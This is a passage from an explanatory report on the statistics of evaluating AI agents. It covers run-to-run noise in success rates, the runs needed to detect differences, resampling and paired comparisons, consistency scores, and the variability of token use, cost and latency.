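Runs with similar totals can still differ on many individual tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) reports three runs each of a plain web agent and three agents that learn from earlier tasks. One of the learning agents, ASI, which writes reusable functions for itself, solved 81, 85 and 85 of the 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as its model. It solved 70 tasks in every run and another 26 in only one or two. Each of those 26 tasks had different results in two of the three possible pairs of runs, so two runs differed on about 17 tasks on average, although their totals never differed by more than four.

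If two agents are compared on a single run each, which one scores higher can depend on the runs chosen. On 106 forum tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent scored 38.7%, 35.8% and 29.2% in three runs, and ASI scored 26.4%, 30.2% and 30.2%. Depending on the pair of runs, the plain agent could lead by 12.3 points or trail by 0.9.

The variance formula doesn't strictly apply to agents like ASI, because they carry what they learn from one task to the next. An early success or failure can therefore affect many later results. Their noise has to be estimated from the spread of scores across several complete passes through the benchmark.

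### Runs needed to detect a difference

Let σ be the standard deviation of a full run's score, and suppose each of two agents has m full runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/m). By the usual 5% standard, researchers call a difference significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, they would detect it only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they need a true difference that is 0.84 standard errors larger. With δ for the true difference:

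δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/m)

m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments. The table gives the full runs needed for each agent:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 1.5, 1% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 53 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
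| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median noise level, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on 500 issues takes nine runs per agent, or 9,000 attempts in all, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36,000 attempts. A 95% chance of detecting the 2-point difference requires 15 runs per agent instead of nine.

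A single run of each agent makes for a weak comparison. If σ is 1.5, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about 35% of the time, and an agent truly 2 points better than its rival will score lower about 17% of the time. Potatmitis and colleagues measured how often the better performer wins on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The best reasoning method outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of single-run pairings, and the best model outscored its nearest rival in 88%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 77% win rate means the lead is about as large as σ, and detecting it reliably would take 15 runs of each method.

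The smallest run counts in the table are too low for most users, because the formula treats σ as known. For a 5-point difference with σ = 1.5, the table gives two runs per agent. Two runs give a 91% chance of detecting the difference if the researcher already knows σ, but only about 45% if the researcher has to estimate it from the four scores. At nine runs per agent, having to estimate σ barely lowers the chance of detection.

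Per-case results give a much better estimate of σ than a few total scores do. If two full runs disagree on 100 of 500 cases, chance would typically move that count by about nine, so the estimate of σ is accurate to within about 5%. This estimate leaves out any shift that affects a whole run.

The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this on their 12 sets of ten scores, and 11 passed. One failure in 12 is about what chance would produce, but ten scores are too few to reveal a moderate departure from a bell curve.

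Since σ² is inversely proportional to N, the formula gives the same total number of attempts for a smaller benchmark of similar cases. With the mix of issues that gave DeepSWE-preview a σ of 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,400 attempts per agent, which means nine full runs of 500 cases or 45 full runs of 100.

### These cases, or cases like them

The calculations so far show which agent is better on the benchmark's own cases. A developer choosing between agents usually wants to know which will do better on other work of the same kind. For that purpose, the score is also uncertain because the designers could have picked different cases.

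Let σ_b² be the variance of p between cases, and σ_w² the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance between runs within a case. If the cases are a random sample, the average over N cases with m runs each has a squared standard error of:

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N · m)

More runs reduce only the part that contains m. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Full runs | Score on these 500 issues | Score on issues like them |
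|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

The 2.1 points for a single run equal the figure calculated by assuming that every issue has the same chance of being solved. That figure is too high for reruns of the same issues but correct for a fresh sample, because a randomly chosen issue is solved with probability 34.4% however much the chances vary between issues. The choice of cases matters more on a smaller benchmark, and it is the main reason Claude Opus 5.5's interval on the 69 tasks of Multi-step SWE ran from 11.6% to 25.7% even after four runs.

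With a fixed number of attempts, a developer can choose between more cases and more runs per case. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that more cases are always better for estimating performance on similar work, because N · m is constant and only σ_b²/N depends on how the attempts are divided. In their example of 400 attempts, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 cases run four times each than with 10 cases run 40 times each. This assumes that σ_b² is five times σ_w², a larger ratio than they measured for any agent, but the reduction is still 65% if the two are equal. Running at least some cases twice is still necessary to measure how much of the variation is noise.

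### Resampling whole cases

The simplest way to get an interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty is the bootstrap, which uses the observed cases as a stand-in for all similar ones:

- Draw N cases at random from the benchmark's N, allowing the same case to come up more than once.
- Each time a case comes up, take all of its runs, and calculate the average score of the whole draw.
- Repeat this thousands of times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

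The draw has to take whole cases because runs of the same case tend to have similar results. In the worked example, treating the 20 results as 20 independent cases gives a standard error of 11.2 points. Treating them as five cases gives 17.7 points, the standard deviation of the five success rates divided by √5.

Dividing by the total number of results instead of the number of questions makes the margin of error too small, and the problem gets worse with more runs per question. Mustahsan and colleagues print a general formula that divides by total results. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and it averaged 22.7%. Their formula would give a margin of ±1.4 points, but they report ±8.7 points, which matches a calculation based on 53 questions.

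Test cases can also be related. If ten issues come from the same software project and need the same rare knowledge, an agent will tend to solve or fail them together. Resampling whole projects instead of single issues accounts for this.

### Comparing two agents case by case

When two agents attempt the same cases, much of the uncertainty about the cases cancels out, because a hard case lowers both scores. Suppose a second agent solves case A of the worked example in all four runs, case C in three of four, and the others never. Its success rate is 35%, compared with 50% for the original agent:

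| Case | Original agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 75% | 0% | 75 |
| C | 50% | 75% | −25 |
| D | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 15 |

If the agents had attempted separate samples of five cases each, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of 28.1 points. Because they attempted the same five cases, the standard error is the standard deviation of the five differences divided by √5, which is 17.0 points. The bootstrap also works here if each draw takes a case together with both agents' results on it.

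Separate intervals for the two models don't account for this pairing, so overlapping intervals, such as those of Opus and Gemini on Bank-World, don't rule out a clear difference on the same tasks.

For single runs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one agent solved and the other failed. With n₁ and n₂ for the number of such cases in each direction, it calculates:

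χ² = (|n₁ − n₂| − 1)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that, out of 500 issues, the first agent solves 70 that the second fails, and the second solves 50 that the first fails. The first agent leads by 4 percentage points, but χ² is only 3.0, so the lead isn't significant. The 120 disagreements don't show that the agents have different strengths either, because by the variance formula, two runs of the same agent, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, would disagree on about 110 issues.

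Pairing removes differences in case difficulty but not run noise, since the agents' runs are separate. It also can't remove real differences in what the agents are good at. Suppose the gap between two agents' chances of success has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases. Even with unlimited runs, the average gap over 500 cases would have a standard error of 0.9 points, so detecting a 2-point lead on similar work 80% of the time would take more cases, 784 in total.

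### When there are few cases

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the bell curve and assumes enough cases to estimate the spread well. In the worked example, it gives an interval of 15% to 85%. But five cases are too few to estimate the spread reliably, so the correct multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution. This widens the interval to between 1% and 99%, which means the five cases provide almost no information about how the agent would do on others.

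Results near 0% or 100% are a problem even on larger benchmarks. If an agent fails 20 cases in one run each, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero, and so does the bootstrap, since every draw contains only failures. But an agent with a 10% chance of passing each case would fail all 20 about 12% of the time. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate at 16.8%.

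The distortion is harder to see in intermediate cases. GPT-4o with web search averaged 6.6% on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues report an interval of 1.0% to 12.2%. The interval is symmetrical, but the true uncertainty probably isn't. The score can't fall below zero, but including one more question of a kind the agent can solve would raise it noticeably. The researchers cite earlier work that found such intervals too narrow on small benchmarks.

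### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that benchmarks also report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation is 1 if the agent always solves some cases and never solves the rest, and 0 if it has the same chance on every case. An agent with a 73% success rate could have either value.

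They tested models 64 times per question on GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. With web search, the results for two models were:

| Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
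| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

A higher success rate can be trustworthy even if the ICC doesn't rise, although they conclude that it can't. On FRAMES, GPT-5's ICC was much lower than GPT-4o's, but after 64 runs its lead of 13.8 points was about 20 times the standard error from run noise, so there is no real doubt that it was better on those 50 questions. How far the lead would carry over to other questions depends on how much it varied between questions, which neither ICC measures.

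A low ICC doesn't necessarily mean a noisy score either. On GAIA's Level 3, GPT-4o had an ICC of only 0.304, but by the variance formula its score would vary by about 4 points between full runs, compared with about 6 for GPT-5, which had a higher ICC. GPT-4o failed so often that there was little variance of any kind, though 4 points is still a lot relative to its score of 6.6%.

The ICC also depends on the number of runs, at least as Mustahsan and colleagues calculate it. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64, and they recommend at least 32 runs for questions like these. Most of the fall occurs because they estimate σ_b² as the variance of the observed success rates, which still contains run noise of σ_w²/m. Working back from the 64-run result, this noise alone would produce an ICC of about 0.35 with eight runs and 0.33 with 16, close to the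 0.341 and 0.322 they report. Subtracting σ_w²/m from that variance removes the bias, so fewer runs might be enough.

### Overdispersion

Many statistical methods for comparing agents start from a model that predicts the chance of success, such as the Rasch model. If the predicted chance is 50%, five independent runs should all succeed or all fail only about 6% of the time. In practice, such unanimous results are often more common, which statisticians call overdispersion.

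Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, extend the Rasch model to allow for it. Their beta-binomial model lets the actual chance for each agent and case vary around the prediction P, and a number κ sets how closely it stays to P. In the usual form of this model, the number of successes in m runs has a variance of:

mP(1 − P) · [1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1)]

When κ is very large, the factor in square brackets is close to 1, leaving the ordinary binomial variance. When P is 50% and κ is 2, every number of successes from zero to five is equally likely, so all five runs would agree in a third of such cases.

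The extended model fitted much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. This underestimate affects comparisons between pairs of agents and methods that save computation by running only the most informative cases.

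More variation than the binomial predicts is compatible with the low noise of full runs on SWE-Bench-Verified if the agent's chances on particular cases are stable but more extreme than the Rasch model predicts. Rerunning those cases then gives mostly the same results, and for the same reason five runs of one case are less informative about the agent's general ability than one run each of five cases. The extra variation could also arise because runs made at the same time share a slow server or a broken website, which would make the score vary more between reruns. Separating these explanations requires more than success counts, such as repeating the runs on different days.

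### A consistency score that counts unanimous cases

Princeton's *Methodology*, which explains the metrics on a public dashboard of agent reliability, gave this formula for outcome consistency in March 2026:

consistency of a case = 1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂) + ε]

Here p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, s² is the sample variance of the results, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The dashboard sets negative values to 0 and averages the scores over the cases. Princeton describes the score as 1 when all runs agree and close to 0 when the results vary as much as possible.

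The formula has no values in between. For m results that are all 0 or 1, the sample variance is always:

s² = p̂(1 − p̂) · m/(m − 1)

When a case has both successes and failures, the ratio is m/(m − 1), apart from the effect of ε. With five runs, it is 1.25 whether the agent succeeded once or four times, so the consistency is −0.25, which the dashboard raises to 0. A case whose runs all agree gets 1. The average consistency is therefore the share of cases on which all runs agreed.

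Counting only the cases the agent solved in every run gives a score of 40% in the worked example, from cases A and E. Case B, which the agent solved in three of four runs, gets the same zero as case C, which it solved in two. The score also falls with more runs, even if the agent stays the same. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a case in each run has a 59% chance of solving it in all five of five runs, and a 35% chance of solving it in all ten of ten. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

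The researchers have since acknowledged a mistake in an early version of the calculation. One way to get a graded score is to compare the average p(1 − p) with the most it could be at the agent's overall success rate:

consistency = 1 − (pass@1 − pass^2) / [pass@1 · (1 − pass@1)]

For the worked example, this is 1 − 0.167/0.25, or one third. Case B contributes more to it than case C because case B's results vary less, and it doesn't steadily fall as runs are added. On a large benchmark it is almost the same as the ICC, so, like the ICC, it reflects how an agent's successes are spread over the cases more than how far its score would move on a rerun.

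## Why token and latency figures are noisy

Each run counts as either 0 or 1 in a success rate, so one unusual run can't move the average far. Token counts and running times have no such limit. An agent that takes a wrong turn may use three times its usual number of tokens and still solve the case. A busy server can double an agent's running time even if the agent does the same work.

### Tokens and time

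Input tokens are everything the harness sends to the model: instructions, tool descriptions and the history so far. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. Cached tokens are input tokens that the server has already processed for an earlier request. The server reuses the saved results, which is faster and cheaper than processing the same text again.

Two runs with the same total number of tokens can cost different amounts because new input, cached input and output tokens have very different prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. Anthropic also charges for writing text into the cache, at a rate that depends on how long the cache keeps it.

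Time to first token is the time between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. As Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, explains, it includes network delays, any wait in the server's queue and the time the model takes to read the input. The model then generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) divides the time for a request in the same way, into waiting, reading and generating. An agent also has to wait for its tools, so for a whole run:

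running time = sum over all actions of (waiting + reading + generating + tool time)

Suppose a server reads 10,000 new input tokens per second and generates 50 output tokens per second. An agent sends a context of 40,000 tokens, 38,000 of them cached, and gets a reply of 300 tokens. Reading takes 0.2 seconds and generating takes 6. Without the cache, reading would take 4 seconds. If the reply is a command to run a 30-second test suite, the tool takes longer than the model with or without the cache. The formula adds these times as if the agent did one thing at a time, so it overestimates the total when an agent runs several tools in parallel.

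### Why input tokens grow so fast

The harness normally sends the whole history again at every action. If the first prompt has s tokens and each action adds d tokens to the history, the total input over n actions is:

total input = n·s + d·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of actions. The table below assumes a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,500 new tokens per action (300 from the model's output and 1,200 from the tool's result). It uses GPT-5's prices and assumes that the server caches all repeated text.

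| Actions | Input tokens | Share cached | Cost | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 million | 93% | $0.21 | $0.95 |
| 50 | 2.34 million | 96% | $0.54 | $3.07 |
| 100 | 8.43 million | 98% | $1.53 | $10.83 |

Going from 50 actions to 100 multiplies the input tokens by 3.6 and the cost by 2.9. Input tokens grow quadratically if the history grows by a steady amount with each action, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential. Compaction slows this growth by shortening the text the model must reprocess.

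A detour increases token use by far more than the length of the text it adds. If the agent wastes five actions at the start of what would have been a 50-action run, it adds 7,500 tokens to the history. The agent reads 65,000 tokens during those five actions, then rereads the extra 7,500 tokens in each of the 50 later actions, which adds another 375,000. The total is 440,000 extra input tokens, almost 60 times the length of the detour. Five wasted actions at the end would also add 440,000 input tokens, because the agent would have to read the long history it had built up by then in each of them.

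Timing matters more when one action adds an unusually large amount of text. If the agent opens a 20,000-token log file at its fifth action out of 50, it rereads the file in each of the 45 later actions, for a total of 900,000 input tokens. If it opens the file at action 45, the total is 100,000, because only five actions remain. Repeated runs usually diverge near the beginning, so an early difference like this can add up over many later actions.

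Published costs also depend on how researchers account for caching. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard calculates costs without the discount for cached tokens. In the example above, this would make a 100-action run look seven times as expensive as it is. Bai and colleagues include the discount, but their formula for GPT-5 prices cached tokens at a fifth of the normal input price instead of the tenth implied by the prices they list.

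### Repeated runs on 500 problems

Bai and colleagues measured how much token use varies when an agent repeats a problem. Each of eight models attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times using the OpenHands harness, for 16,000 runs in total. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The largest difference between runs of the same problem was about 30-fold. Problems that used more tokens on average also varied more between runs.

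The ratio of the highest token count to the lowest is easy to understand, but it tends to rise with the number of runs, because each new run can set a new maximum or minimum. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, doesn't have this problem. If the logarithms of the token counts follow a bell curve, an average ratio of 2 over four runs corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about one third. The same agents would show an average ratio of about 2.7 over ten runs.

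Bai and colleagues found that more expensive runs were not much more accurate. They ranked each model's four runs at a problem from cheapest to most expensive, then compared success rates across the ranks. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell among the runs that used the most. Hard problems needing more tokens can't explain this, because they compared runs of the same problem.

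A run may become expensive because the agent has already made a mistake and is trying to fix it, so the extra tokens didn't necessarily cause the failures. Agents viewed and edited the same files much more often in expensive runs, which fits this explanation. A token limit would stop some of these runs early, but it would also stop some that were about to succeed.

The agents also used more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. All eight models solved 230 of the problems and all eight failed 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the shared failures than on the shared successes, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. The models ranked similarly by token use in both groups, so the differences between them weren't just a result of which problems each model solved. Over all the problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average at least 1.5 million more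 tokens than GPT-5.

Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use poorly. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.32, where 0 means no association. Of the problems that experts thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

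The models couldn't predict their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect the code and estimate how many tokens a solution would take, without writing one. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model usually guessed too low, especially for input tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a problem as on attempting it, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on predicting as on attempting.

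### A score for resource consistency

Rabanser and colleagues turn the variation in an agent's use of resources into a score between 0 and 1. For each task, they calculate the coefficient of variation (CV) of each resource over repeated runs, then take:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

Princeton's explanation of the metric lists six resources: cost, time, API calls, actions, errors and time per call. An agent that uses exactly the same resources on every run scores 1.

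Suppose four runs of one case use 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8 million tokens. The mean is 1.5 million and the median is 1.15 million. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of runs, is 0.88 million, so the coefficient of variation is 0.58 and the score for this one resource is 0.56. Without the 2.8-million-token run, the coefficient of variation would be 0.14 and the score 0.87. Dividing by the number of runs instead would raise the four-run score to 0.60, so a published score should include its formula.

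Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of GAIA and of a corrected set of airline tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported it. On Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the two benchmarks, the agents' resource consistency ranges from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to average coefficients of variation of roughly 0.39 to 0.21. Accuracy doesn't predict this score well, since one agent with an accuracy of 79.1% and another with 27.6% both got 0.79.

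The type of task made a clearer difference. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA* reports scores from 0.54 to 0.69 for 12 agents, all below the 0.77 to 0.85 that Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports for 13 agents. GAIA's agents search the open web, where they can take many routes and page load times can vary, while the airline agents use a small set of tools in a simulated database. Most models also became less consistent on GAIA's harder levels, where Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions.

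Averaging the six resources can give rare events a lot of weight. If an agent makes a single error across five runs, the coefficient of variation for errors is at least 2. This would lower the score from 1 to about 0.72 even if the other five resources were identical in every run. The score also includes failed runs, so an agent that sometimes gives up early looks inconsistent even if all its successful runs use the same amount of each resource.

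### What changes latency when the tokens stay the same

The time a request takes can vary much more than the amount of work it involves. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same requests to several model services once an hour for five days in July 2025. They set the temperature to 0 and limited each reply to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took from 6.5 to almost 450 seconds, a 69-fold difference.

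Some services responded at much steadier speeds than others. The coefficient of variation was 0.04 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.37 for GPT-4o and 1.35 for Llama-3.1-70B. At times the 405-billion-parameter Llama model replied faster than the 70-billion-parameter one, although it does much more computation for each token. A developer who timed both models only at those moments could have concluded that the larger one was generally faster.

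Bian and colleagues suggest that requests queued for a limited number of GPUs, or that the cloud computers' performance varied. A later test of OpenAI's priority service supports the idea that the provider's capacity matters. Paying for priority cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and its coefficient of variation from 0.26 to 0.16.

Several other conditions can change the time without changing the number of tokens:

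- Batching: each user's speed can change as other requests join or leave the batch.
- Caching: the server has to read the whole history again if it has dropped the cached results. This could happen while the agent waits for a slow tool.
- Hardware and software: Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that the speed of the same open-weight model varied between providers. By their estimate, choosing among providers for each request would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's average output speed by about 90% compared with using DeepSeek's own service.
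- Location: in Bian and colleagues' tests, the coefficient of variation for Llama-3.1-70B was 1.35 from Wisconsin, 1.06 from Utah and 0.43 from South Carolina.

Requests to one address may also go to different machines or different models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) studies gateways, which are companies that resell access to many models through one interface. It treats response times that have a high coefficient of variation, or that cluster around two or more values, as a sign that the gateway may be switching models. This is only supporting evidence, because a queue can produce similar patterns.

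Latency can have a low coefficient of variation even when service is poor. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) tested the serving programs vLLM and SGLang with requests from simulated agents. In one test with long prompts, vLLM was so overloaded that the median time to first token was 63 seconds. The slowest requests took only about twice as long as a typical one, because nearly every request waited in a long queue. When a server is less busy, most requests start quickly and a few wait behind others, so the relative spread can be much larger even though users wait less.

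An agent's running time should vary proportionally less than the time of a single request, because a run adds up many requests. If the delays were independent, a coefficient of variation of 1.35 for one request would fall to 0.19 for the total of 50 similar requests. But delays within a run are probably correlated, since a busy server can stay busy for hours. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that demand follows daily and weekly routines, and that providers may handle peaks by shortening prompts or switching to compressed models, which could lower the quality of answers as well as change their speed. Bian and colleagues made only one call an hour, so their data can't be used to measure how closely delays within a run are correlated.

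Tools add their own delays. Bian and colleagues also timed a web agent on 30 tasks that required it to explore real websites. Fetching and processing a site's first page took a median of about six seconds. Web access, which a faster model would not speed up, took as much as 53.7% of the agent's total time.

### How failures distort the averages

Failed runs can make an agent look more or less efficient than it is. An agent that gives up after three actions uses few tokens, while one that keeps trying to solve an impossible task uses many. If an update makes an agent give up sooner on hard cases, its average token use falls even if the agent has not improved.

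Leaving out the failed runs can also mislead, because a weak agent may succeed only at the easiest cases, which are also likely to need the fewest tokens. Its successful runs will then have a low average token count. Bai and colleagues avoided this by comparing the models on the 230 problems that all of them solved. The comparison is fair for those problems, but it doesn't measure how many tokens the models use on harder ones.

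Time limits hide the longest runs. Suppose an agent would take 20, 30, 40 and 100 minutes in four runs, but the harness stops it after 60:

| | No limit | 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 47.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| Median time | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The time limit makes the agent look both faster and more consistent. Dropping the stopped run would lower the mean further, to 30 minutes. The median doesn't change, because the limit stopped fewer than half of the runs. Rabanser and colleagues stopped runs after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, which may have raised slow agents' consistency scores. Researchers should report how many runs hit the limit, and can use survival analysis to estimate average times from both finished and stopped runs.

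### Cost per success

Cost per run doesn't show what a user pays for a finished piece of work. A better measure for that purpose is:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

Cost per success equals the average cost per run divided by the success rate. Suppose one agent costs $0.40 per run and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time. The first is cheaper per run but costs $2.00 per success, compared with $1.25 for the second.

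The difference is larger if someone has to check the results. If checking costs $1 per run, the first agent's cost per success rises to $7.00 and the second's to $2.50, because the user has to check five of the first agent's results for every good one.

Cost per success can be misleading when cases differ in difficulty. In the five-case worked example, the agent succeeded in 10 of its 20 runs. If each run cost $1, the cost per success would be $2 for the whole benchmark, but $1 for case A, $1.33 for B, $2 for C and $4 for D. Case E would have no cost per success because the agent never solved it, so a user with a similar task shouldn't expect to solve it for $2.

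A higher price doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. In the reasoning tests by Potatmitis and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 was the most expensive of 12 models and had the lowest average score, 0.23. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.65 at about a twentieth of the cost.

### Comparing two agents' costs

The mean is the right figure for a token budget, even when the median describes a typical run better. The runs of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8 million tokens have a median of 1.15 million, but their mean is 1.5 million, so 1,000 similar runs would use about 1.5 billion tokens. With only a few runs, publishing all the values is best. Estimating extreme percentiles takes far more data, and Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 measurements for the 99th percentile.

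When two agents attempt the same cases, researchers can compare their costs within each case. Here are the average token counts, in millions, for two invented agents:

| Case | First agent | Second agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.13 |
| Total | 9.7 | 9.85 | 1.02 |

The second agent uses half as many tokens on three of the four cases but slightly more in total, because it uses more on case 4, which is much larger than the others. To give every case equal weight, researchers can average the logarithms of the ratios and convert the result back. This gives 0.61, or 39% fewer tokens on a typical case. With logarithms, a doubling and a halving also cancel out, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The total is still the right comparison for someone who expects to pay for this mix of work.

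Detecting a small difference in average cost on a single case takes many runs. The earlier sample-size formula applies if the coefficient of variation replaces the standard deviation and the difference is a fraction of the mean. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, it gives:

| Coefficient of variation | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 |
| 0.33 | about 170 |
| 0.5 | 393 |

Averaging over many cases makes this much more practical. If 500 cases have similar costs and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, one full run of each agent is enough to detect a 10% difference on those cases. But a few expensive cases can dominate the total and make the benchmark behave like a smaller one. If μᵢ is the average cost of case i and all cases have the same coefficient of variation, the effective number of cases is:

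(μ₁ + … + μ_N)² / (μ₁² + … + μ_N²)

If 50 of the 500 cases each use ten times as many tokens as the others, the effective number of cases is only 166, so the same comparison takes three full runs of each agent.

Researchers comparing two agents' running times, like those comparing success rates, should spread both agents' runs over the same hours and days. They can also interleave the runs so that both agents attempt each case close together in time and in random order. Recording the waiting, reading, generating and tool times separately shows whether an agent was slow because it did more work or because it waited longer for the server.
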